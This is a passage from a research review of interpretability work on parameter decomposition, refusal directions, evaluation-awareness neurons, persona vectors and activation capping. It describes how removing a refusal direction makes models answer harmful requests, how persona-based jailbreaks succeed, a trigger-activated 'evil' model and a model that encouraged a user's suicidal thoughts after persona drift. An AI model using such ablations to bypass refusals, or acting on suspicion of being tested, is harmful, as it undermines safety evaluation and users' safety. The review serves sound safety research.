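That variation between seeds also matters when calling a subcomponent *the* mechanism for a behaviour. Transcoders with the usual training were more consistent than VPD across seeds, averaging 0.81 for single-layer transcoders and 0.61 for those that write to several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this counts against VPD, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

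### Attention, pronouns and brackets

An attention head scores tokens by comparing the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones. VPD decomposes the query and key matrices for all six heads in a layer together, so a single subcomponent can act in several heads.

In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to the previous token and others just before it. One head does this most strongly, and a conventional analysis would call it the "previous-token head". But when the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been attending to them. Ablating only that one head would have left part of the behaviour in place. The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, active on punctuation,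 brackets and line breaks, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text.

Bushnaq and colleagues followed a computation through all four layers by giving the model "The princess lost", after which it predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the subcomponents behind that prediction and estimated how strongly each one influenced the others. In one pathway, attention in the last layer carries information about gender forward from "princess". Removing one of this pathway's subcomponents from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". In the other pathway, an MLP in the third layer responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

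A search without an adversary returned six subcomponents, which predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895 and also worked for "The lady lost". They are an incomplete explanation because they produce "her" without suppressing the computations that favour other words. When an adversary partly restored other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search with an adversary returned 150 subcomponents, and the probability then fell only to 0.443.

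Bushnaq and colleagues consider it a warning sign when a small circuit predicts the answer more confidently than the original model does. By that standard, their larger circuit also shows the warning sign, because it gives "her" a probability of 1.000 without adversarial masks.

The bracket example shows more directly what a test without adversarial masks can miss. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention-output subcomponents at that position from the full model cuts the probability to 0.015, so the model depends on them. When the researchers removed them from a circuit of 158 subcomponents and used the importance values as masks, the probability stayed at about 1.000. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021. Two MLP subcomponents determine the type of bracket. Without them, the model still predicted a closing symbol, but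 it shifted probability to others such as ")".

These circuits show how strongly one subcomponent affected another on a single prompt, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the circuit alone. The researchers also lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and regard the rank-one limit and the frequency penalty as stand-ins for one.

### Editing the model by hand

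If a subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, changing what it writes should change the model's behavior predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)". They chose a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the opening character of an emoticon but has little or no activation on the same character elsewhere. They replaced its write vector with one that promotes the letter "o". Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

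The edit was precise, but ordinary training could match it. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA caused fewer unwanted changes than the hand edit in text around emoticons, but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it caused fewer in both. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons after seeing that a few subcomponents seemed to deal with nothing else. Editing by hand may still be useful when there are few good training examples, as is often the case for rare behaviour.

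### Larger models

VPD's developers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in their announcement post, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Two later papers give reasons for and against that view.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the computation needed by decomposing only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs. The remainder handles everything else and stays active on ordinary text. They first extracted the subcomponents of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

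They then worked with a 12-layer model that, in Python code, completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They made the model swap the two completions by exchanging the write vectors in two pairs of subcomponents, with almost no change to its output on most other text. When they decomposed the model using only these two prompts, as Christensen and Smith had done with their two sentences, removing the resulting subcomponents badly disrupted the model's output on unrelated text, because the subcomponents fitted the prompts but were arbitrary everywhere else.

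Outside criticism comes from Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied VPD and their own method, ASPD, to one matrix from each of three models. In one test, a language model was given four examples on which a subcomponent was active and one on which a different subcomponent was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. In another, they removed the subcomponents that most affected a chosen SAE feature and measured how precisely this targeted the feature compared with removing random subcomponents, where a precision of 1 means no better than random.

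| Model | Intruder test, VPD | Intruder test, ASPD | Edit precision, VPD | Edit precision, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were close to meaningless by these measures. Cao and colleagues attribute this to its training signal, which travels back from the model's final output through every later layer. ASPD instead learns to reproduce the matrix's own output, and pairs each piece of the weights with an SAE-like feature.

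Part of the gap may come from tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues report that several of VPD's settings usually need extensive adjustment for each new model. On their own model, VPD's subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder features once they ignored importance values below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried similar cut-offs, but VPD still scored near chance on the larger models.

ASPD's training also drops VPD's requirements that the pieces sum to the weights and that the unneeded ones can be safely removed in any combination. The resulting pieces are easier to interpret and edit, but there is less reason to believe they are the model's own parts. Cao and colleagues note that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, so ASPD may also split features as transcoders do.

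### Refusal and persona

None of these studies examined refusal or persona. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a base model trained only on the Pile, which has no assistant persona and has not learned to refuse requests. Cao and colleagues decomposed only one attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B.

The closest work on refusal moves whole blocks of weights between models. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the refusal behaviour that transferred came mainly from MLPs, particularly in layers 8 to 11. This narrows down where a model stores refusal but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't explain how the model computes it. For persona, a direction that works on activations may not work on weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a set of persona directions from the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but removing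 them from the weight updates had no effect.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's method, applied to harmful requests, looks like the most practical way to begin. It would return everything the model uses to process those requests, including the parts that handle grammar and the chat format, so researchers would still have to find the subcomponents that matter only when the model refuses. In the CSS experiment, many of the 1,638 subcomponents were also active on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that a model may perform one task by several redundant routes. A decomposition could reproduce the behaviour with one route and leave the others in the remainder, so the model might still refuse after researchers removed that route.

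A persona is difficult for a different reason: a default character may influence every token the model writes. VPD separates mechanisms largely by finding inputs that need one but not another. In the online discussion *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant said that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position of every prompt. Warmth and formality in an assistant's default voice could be two such circuits. To separate them, researchers would need text on which the model shows each trait without the other.

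## Splitting refusal into components

Most research on the parts of refusal uses directions in activation space, and much of it responds to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then chose the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. Removing this direction largely stopped the models refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed in most models, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently.

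The harmful instructions differ from the harmless ones in content as well as in being refused, so the direction could represent danger, the decision to decline, or both. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction while Gemma 7B was responding to a request for the benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This reply would make sense if the direction made the request look dangerous. But chat models usually cite harm when they refuse, so it would also make sense if the direction represented only the decision to decline. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger", and describe the paper as an existence proof.

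### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Separating the effect of harmful content from that of refusal requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Suppose harmful content adds a vector *H* to the average activation and refusing adds a vector *R*.

| Request | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | *H* + *R* | *H* |
| Harmless | *R* | 0 |

The usual contrast subtracts the bottom right cell from the top left and gives *H* + *R*. Subtracting within a row gives *R* alone.

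According to the summary in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a different refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. It also gave causal evidence that the two are separable. This order is plausible because the model has read the whole request by the end of the instruction, but starts predicting its reply only after the markers that close the user's turn. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. A monitor could catch this case by reading the harmfulness direction, but could miss it if it read only the refusal direction.

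*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for all four cells. The usual refusal direction had a cosine of 0.47 with the direction for refusing among harmful prompts, and 0.10 with the direction for refusing among harmless prompts. If *H* and *R* were at right angles, *R* would account for 22% of the squared length of *H* + *R* by the first figure and 1% by the second. Either way, most of the usual refusal direction would represent harmful content.

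The two estimates of *R* should also match each other, but their cosine was only 0.28. Refusing a harmless request apparently involves a different internal change from refusing a harmful one, so the table above is too simple. The prompts within each row may also differ in content, because the harmless prompts a model refuses often sound harmful, and the harmful ones it answers may be milder or less explicit.

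### Cones and independence

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions instead of computing averages. They started with a random vector and adjusted it so that adding more of it would make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

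Removing the trained directions caused less damage than removing the differences in means. For Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.3 points, while removing the trained direction lowered it by 4.4. Across seven models, the average loss was about 40% smaller with the trained directions. Part of the usual refusal direction therefore seems to affect other behaviour and isn't needed to control refusal.

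The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that meet the same conditions. They trained *N* vectors *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ, each of length 1 and all at right angles. The cone consists of every non-zero sum

λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with no negative λ.

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It contains 0.6*b*₁ + 0.8*b*₂ but not *b*₁ − *b*₂. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in smaller models.

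A cone does not prove that refusal has several parts. Suppose a model had a single refusal direction *r*, with the vectors *b* spread evenly around it. In an *N*-dimensional cone, each vector would have a cosine of 1/√*N* with *r*, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.45 in five. Adding any of them would push the activation along *r*. Removing one from an activation that lies along *r* would reduce the activation's component along *r* by 1/*N*, which is half in two dimensions and a fifth in five. That could be enough to stop some refusals, and the effect would weaken as dimensions were added, as it did in the experiment.

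To show that refusal has several parts, the directions found must not affect one another, and being at right angles doesn't guarantee this. Removing one of two directions at right angles leaves the activation's extent along the other unchanged at that layer, but a neuron in a later layer may respond to the first direction and write along the second. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and found that removing either one reduced how strongly later activations aligned with the other.

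They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one from the activations doesn't change the other's cosine with the activations at any layer considered. By penalising changes in these cosines during training, the researchers found several refusal directions that approximately met the condition. Each affected refusal more than random vectors did, although those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means.

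This is better evidence that refusal depends on several signals. It does not show several separate decisions to refuse, because independent signals could all feed one decision later in the network. The researchers also trained every direction on the same target responses, which they generated using the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the resulting mechanisms are.

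### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous. They may be unable to open an attachment, or have too little information to answer. Joad and colleagues built 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks to cover this range:

- Six concern safety or content policy: general safety, a second set of safety concerns, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice.
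- Two ask for things the model can't do. "Unsupported" requests need abilities it lacks, and "humanizing" requests treat it as a person.
- Two are underspecified, with either missing information or no determinate answer.
- One, from the benchmark XSTest, is meant to capture over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

For each set, they computed the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 benign ones in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. In Gemma, directions from different samples of the same category had average cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so 32 prompts were enough for a stable result.

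Directions from different categories were much less alike. Only 18 of the 55 pairs have cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, the range the paper describes as typical, while 26 are higher and 11 are lower. The closest pair, hate speech and help with crimes, has a cosine of 0.92. The directions form two clusters, one with safety and content policy and the other with inability and underspecification.

A cosine near 0.5 is hard to interpret here because ten of the 11 directions subtract an average activation taken over the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the average activations for two kinds of non-compliance are as far from each other as each is from the benign average. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of non-compliance have nothing in common.

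The XSTest direction has its own benign prompts, so its similarities are more informative. Its cosine similarity is 0.72 with the direction for help with crimes and −0.06 with the direction for incomplete requests. Its name is misleading, because the appendix says its non-compliant side consists of XSTest's unsafe prompts, which makes it another safety direction.

Topic could also explain some of the differences. Joad and colleagues labelled the prompts by subject and found that every category covers many subjects, but the proportions can still differ between categories. They also rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic. They then rebuilt the directions from the rewritten prompts and used them to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing inability rose from 6 to 26. Three rewrites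 towards safety added only four to seven safety refusals, and two other rewrites produced no increase. The starting figures come from the unsteered model, so a comparison with the original directions would show more clearly what the rewriting changed.

### Is there a single control knob?

Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 directions act as a single control for refusal. They steered each model on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. In the main results, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. But when a model refuses nearly every prompt, its refusal rates can't show whether the directions differ in effect.

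The appendix gives results for weaker steering. The table below shows the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused at each steering strength. Strengths are percentages of the strength used in the main results.

| Direction | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Humanizing requests | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| General safety | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
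| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

At 30% strength, the professional-advice direction caused more than twice as many refusals of harmless requests as the incomplete-request direction. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths, but argue that they follow the same trade-off at different speeds. Some figures support this. The humanizing direction at 60% and the crime direction at 30% both made Gemma refuse 66% of harmless requests, and it refused 100% and 98% of harmful ones, respectively.

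However, this test leaves little room for the trade-offs to differ, because Gemma refused at least 89% of the harmful requests in every condition, even with the weakest steering. To test the knob, researchers would need even weaker steering, or requests that the model refuses only some of the time.

The refusal rates before steering are also unclear. The researchers chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group, and they state that both rates rise from there. But under the weakest steering, Gemma refused only 20 to 29% of harmless requests. With no steering, Llama refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones. The unsteered models in these runs probably refused less often than the researchers intended.

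Qwen is a counterexample, because steering it along the incomplete-request direction does not control refusal. Steering left its refusal rates at 50% on harmful prompts and 47% on harmless ones, almost exactly the intended starting point. In a separate test on 25 harmful prompts that Qwen had originally refused, 60% of the steered responses were not refusals.

The directions also change the reason a model gives for refusing. All of Gemma's refusals cited its inability to do what the user asked when it was steered with the humanizing direction, and harm or ethics when it was steered with the general-safety direction. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason under humanizing steering (48%).

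Results for underspecified requests depend on what counts as a refusal. The automatic classifier matched human annotators on 96.3% of the XSTest responses on which the annotators agreed with one another. On disputed cases, it tended to count requests for clarification as refusals. For example, it labeled a response as a refusal when the model asked what kind of food a friend likes before recommending a restaurant, even though the model had not declined to help.

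### What remains after removal

If all 11 directions controlled the same mechanism, removing any of them should have much the same effect. Joad and colleagues report that removing a single safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals but leaves about 30 to 50% of refusals in the four non-safety categories. They infer that the non-safety refusals use additional components.

These figures come from 47 prompts per category, all of which Gemma had refused before the intervention. Afterward, 34 to 45% of Gemma's non-safety refusals remained. The figures describe Llama and Qwen less well, since their ranges were wider (11 to 49% and 15 to 47%) and Llama still refused 43% of one safety set. Removing a safety direction also eliminated more than half of Gemma's refusals in every non-safety category, which suggests that safety and non-safety refusals share a large component.

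The results summarized in the main text come from a different pool of prompts and are hard to reconcile with that account. Removing the general-safety direction ended only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 14.1% of Llama's and 12.5% of Qwen's. The choice of prompts does not explain the gap, because even on safety and content-policy prompts alone, removing the direction ended only 2.5% of Gemma's refusals, compared with at least 85% on every such set in the other test. The two tests probably used different directions, although the paper describes both as safety directions.

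For ten of the 11 directions in the same summary, removing the direction ended at most 4% of Gemma's refusals, although adding it could make Gemma refuse nearly everything. There is little sign that Gemma depends on any one of these directions to refuse. But removal can underestimate a component's role. Prakash and colleagues (2026), cited by Joad and colleagues, found refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones.

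Directions built from 33 prompts, split equally among all 11 categories, ended an average of 35.0% of refusals in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma, according to the appendix. The results for Qwen ranged from 17% to 64% depending on which prompts were sampled. The last row of the summary gives much higher figures for an equal mixture (87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%), which the paper cites as evidence of a shared component, but the appendix shows that they come from directions built in other ways. A mixed direction does generally transfer better than one from a single category, but the shared component is much less reliable than the main text suggests.

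### A shared core of features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma and Llama. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Steering with the average direction of the top ten features increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. When they rebuilt each category's direction from its top-ranked features, the average cosine similarity with the original was between 0.85 and 0.97.

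They describe the features as a shared core with a specialised tail. At each of three layers in Gemma, they listed the 1,000 highest-ranked of the dictionary's 16,384 features for each category. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. A language model labelled some of these shared features as requests for harmful content or disinformation. Features in the tail concerned narrower topics, such as anonymous threats or requests to transcribe audio.

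This core may look large only because the lists are long. An SAE activates only a small fraction of its features on any token, and the researchers recorded one token per prompt, so probably far fewer than 1,000 features separate the two groups. The remaining places in each list would then go to features with differences of zero or close to it, and a fixed tie-breaking rule could put the same ones in every list.

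The overlaps give reason to doubt that the lists capture what the directions have in common. At the layer where the researchers computed Gemma's directions, the lists for humanizing requests and XSTest share 936 features, although the two directions have a cosine of only 0.24. The directions for the second safety set and help with crimes are much closer, with a cosine of 0.89, but their lists share only 789 features. The overlap among the ten features used for steering would better measure the core.

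The labels also vary with the examples the model is shown. It labelled one recurring feature as commissioned messages that harm the public when given examples from all the data sets, but as requests for unsupported media when given examples from only one. The feature could have two meanings, or it could respond to something simpler that both kinds of prompt share, such as an instruction to produce content.

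### Refusal before instruction tuning

If base models already refuse, instruction tuning may strengthen an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one. Joad and colleagues cite *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a 2024 forum post by Kissane and colleagues, for the finding that base models refuse to a substantial degree and that refusal directions from instruction-tuned models also work in them. They also cite the post for the claim that the mechanism is much weaker in base models. Both can be true if base models refuse less reliably than instruction-tuned models.

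A refusal from a base model is difficult to interpret. Recent web text contains many conversations in which chatbots decline requests, so a base model given a harmful question in a chat format may predict a refusal because such conversations tend to continue that way. This would still be learned refusal, but it would depend on the model identifying the text as a conversation with an assistant. Testing models trained on older data, or using prompts without a chat format, would help distinguish this from a more general tendency to decline harmful requests.

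A direction that transfers to the base model can control refusal there, but the base model may not use that direction when it refuses without steering. To find out, researchers would need to extract the direction from prompts that the base model itself refused or answered, then test whether removing it reduces those refusals. Joad and colleagues did not test base models.

### Refusal and the suspicion of a test

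A model may also refuse because it recognises that it is being tested. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes write that they suspect a test. In earlier studies, steering models away from awareness of being tested reduced refusals. But a steering vector for that awareness may overlap with refusal, so the reduction does not show that the suspicion caused the refusals.

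*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to separate refusal from stated suspicion of being evaluated in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The researchers compared each MLP neuron's activation in sentences that state this suspicion with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed each of the neurons with the largest differences at its average activation in the other sentences. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, doing this to 10,000 neurons reduced the share of responses that stated a suspicion from 14.0% to 1.5% and the refusal rate from 31.0% to 22.3%.

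The intervention reduced refusals even where there was no stated suspicion to remove. On a second benchmark, SORRY-Bench, the researchers selected questions on which QwQ stated no suspicion before or after the intervention. Altering 30,000 neurons reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while altering 30,000 random neurons reduced them only to 54.5%.

The selected neurons also contribute directly to refusal. Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' combined output that lies along a refusal direction. The original intervention on 10,000 neurons had lowered the refusal rate on SORRY-Bench from 59.7% to 54.0%. With this part preserved, the rate was 57.3%, so the part accounts for 3.3 of the 5.7 points lost. The researchers divided the remaining loss according to whether the original response had stated a suspicion. The ranges in brackets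 are 95% intervals.

| Neurons altered | Fall in refusals | Due to output along the refusal direction | Remaining fall, suspicion originally stated | Remaining fall, no suspicion stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 51% (0 to 97) | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 57% (35 to 83) | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 48% (31 to 64) | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) |

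Feng and colleagues conclude that the stated suspicion explains only 4 to 10% of the fall. That share is small partly because only 108 of the 1,320 original responses (8%) stated a suspicion. With 10,000 neurons altered, the remaining fall is roughly two to three percentage points within each group, so responses that had stated a suspicion were affected about as much as the others. This supports the view that the text itself matters little, but the share explained would be larger on a benchmark where models state the suspicion more often.

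The last column could include the effect of unspoken awareness. A probe for this awareness gave lower readings after the intervention. But on prompts, before any reasoning had begun, altering 30,000 random neurons lowered the readings about half as much as the intervention did. Some of the change therefore probably comes from disturbing so many neurons at once. The last column could also include refusal itself. The researchers preserved only one refusal direction per layer, so if Wollschläger and colleagues are right that refusal has several, the intervention would still have weakened the others.

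The refusal analysis covers only QwQ-32B, but it identifies a practical problem for safety testing. An evaluator might suppress a model's awareness of being tested to see how it would behave in ordinary use. If the neurons suppressed for this purpose also produce refusals, the model would refuse less during the test than in ordinary use, and the evaluator would underestimate its safety.

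## Mapping traits and the default assistant persona

Researchers can collect refusals simply by sending a model harmful requests. Traits such as malice are harder to collect because chat models rarely show them unprompted. The persona-vector procedure, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets around this by instructing the model to show the trait:

1. Write a short description of the trait. A language model turns it into contrasting system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation), a set of questions and a scoring rubric.
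2. Have the model under study answer the questions under both kinds of prompt, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite.
3. Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and separately for coherence. Keep only coherent answers that do what their prompt asked.
4. Average the residual stream over all the tokens of each answer, average the results on each side, and subtract.
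5. Steer the model with the resulting vector on new questions, and score the answers.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per persona. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 20 questions for the final test in *Shifting the Gradient*.

Averaging over whole answers suits traits, as it does in turn-averaged SAEs, but the resulting vector also reflects the answers' vocabulary. If the malicious answers are full of threats, the "evil" vector will partly represent threatening language.

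### Monitoring and preventing a trait

Researchers monitor a trait by measuring how far a model's activations extend along the trait's vector. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to turn evil when given a trigger. Answers whose activations extended further along the evil vector received higher evil scores, and without the trigger both measures stayed near their baselines. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), system prompts requested a trait at five levels of strength, and the readings rose roughly in line with the level requested. Researchers induced the trait deliberately in both cases, but a monitor in real use would have to detect weaker traits that nobody asked for.

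Persona vectors can also stop a model from learning a trait. In preventative steering, researchers add the vector while they fine-tune the model and remove it afterwards. Suppose fitting malicious training data requires a value of 4 along the evil vector, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 4. If steering already adds 6, training changes the weights to produce −2 instead, and the model stays at −2 once the steering is removed.

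Grant and colleagues found this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they added the evil vector, the training signal along it switched from amplifying to suppressing. A sycophancy vector and a random vector of equal length both protected the model less well. Preventative steering also reduced malice in models that had already learned it.

Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on hallucination in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*. They taught the same Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination vector while the model answered brought its hallucination score back to the baseline of about 20, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount while keeping accuracy at 79%, and it left scores on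 the knowledge test MMLU intact. When the training data encouraged none of the traits, preventative steering left the evil score near zero and lowered the sycophancy and hallucination scores to about zero.

MMLU doesn't measure refusal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to 89–100%. They then repeated the training with preventative steering and measured how often the models gave harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

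| Model | Trait encouraged | Trait score, strongest steering | Harmful answers, no steering | Harmful answers, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
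| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

With the hallucination data, steering sharply reduced harmful answers but left most of the hallucination in place. Tang and colleagues infer that the hallucination vector affects refusal more strongly than hallucination. However, they note that the hallucination data seem to have damaged refusal, so steering may have prevented some of that damage. Running the same test with a random vector, and on the original models, would help separate the two explanations. Each figure comes from a single run.

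The results also depend on the benchmark. On Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy steering left the HarmBench result unchanged but raised compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest from 42% to 59%.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that persona and refusal directions interact even though they are nearly at right angles, so studying refusal alone misses part of the mechanism. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) likewise reports that a defence against role-play attacks worked best when it addressed both persona and refusal.

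### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector describes one trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps hundreds of characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to see where each model's default assistant lies among them.

The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, including "consultant", "gamer", "ghost" and "hive". They combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers per role. A judge model separated full role-play from partial role-play, in which the tested model still identifies as an AI. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations for the two types separately and dropped any group with fewer than ten answers. This left between 377 and 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

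They then applied principal component analysis to these vectors and kept several orthogonal components instead of only the first. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end of the first component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the range away from the evaluators' end. It was nearer the middle on the other leading components.

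Different models' residual streams do not share axes, so the researchers could not compare the components directly. For each model, they listed every role's cosine similarity with the first component, then correlated the lists between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second component, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the first component ran from traits such as "flippant" and "bitter" to "calm" and "methodical".

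The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all the full role-play vectors. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. Lu and colleagues recommend this definition for other models, where the first component might be something else.

Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to adopt the character in the prompt. For example, when told to be an economist, Qwen normally described itself as developed by Alibaba, but after steering it described itself as born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

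### Drift and activation capping

To see whether models leave their default persona without being told to, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when the simulated user sought emotional support or pressed them about AI self-awareness. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

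The content of the latest user message was a good predictor of a model's position on the axis, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77 (1 would be perfect). Some of the drift may therefore be a direct response to increasingly unusual messages rather than a gradual slide.

Distance from the assistant end of the axis is also an imperfect predictor of harmful answers. When the first turn of a conversation assigned a role, the model's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered a harmful question in the second turn. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

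Coding may not keep a model in its intended persona indefinitely. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations as coding agents in long sessions and found that some changed persona substantially. It measured behaviour rather than activations. Compacting the conversation history did not reliably undo the change, but a one-time intervention that the paper calls an anchor largely restored the intended manner.

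Lu and colleagues limited drift with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum for an activation's extent along the Assistant Axis. If the minimum is 5, capping adds 2 along the axis to an activation with an extent of 3 and leaves one with an extent of 8 unchanged. They applied capping at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. These jailbreaks are prompts that assign the model a character willing to comply. Combined performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of roughly 26 to 35%.

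The benefit may be smaller on new prompts, because the researchers used these tests to choose the layers and the minimum. They set the minimum at about the default assistant's average, so capping probably also changes around half of the activations in ordinary answers. They describe this level as the 25th percentile of their role-play data, but the default assistant is at the high end of that range, so they presumably counted down from the assistant end. None of the four capability tests measures fiction or role-play, where the user wants the model to leave the default persona.

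### Persona vectors during pretraining

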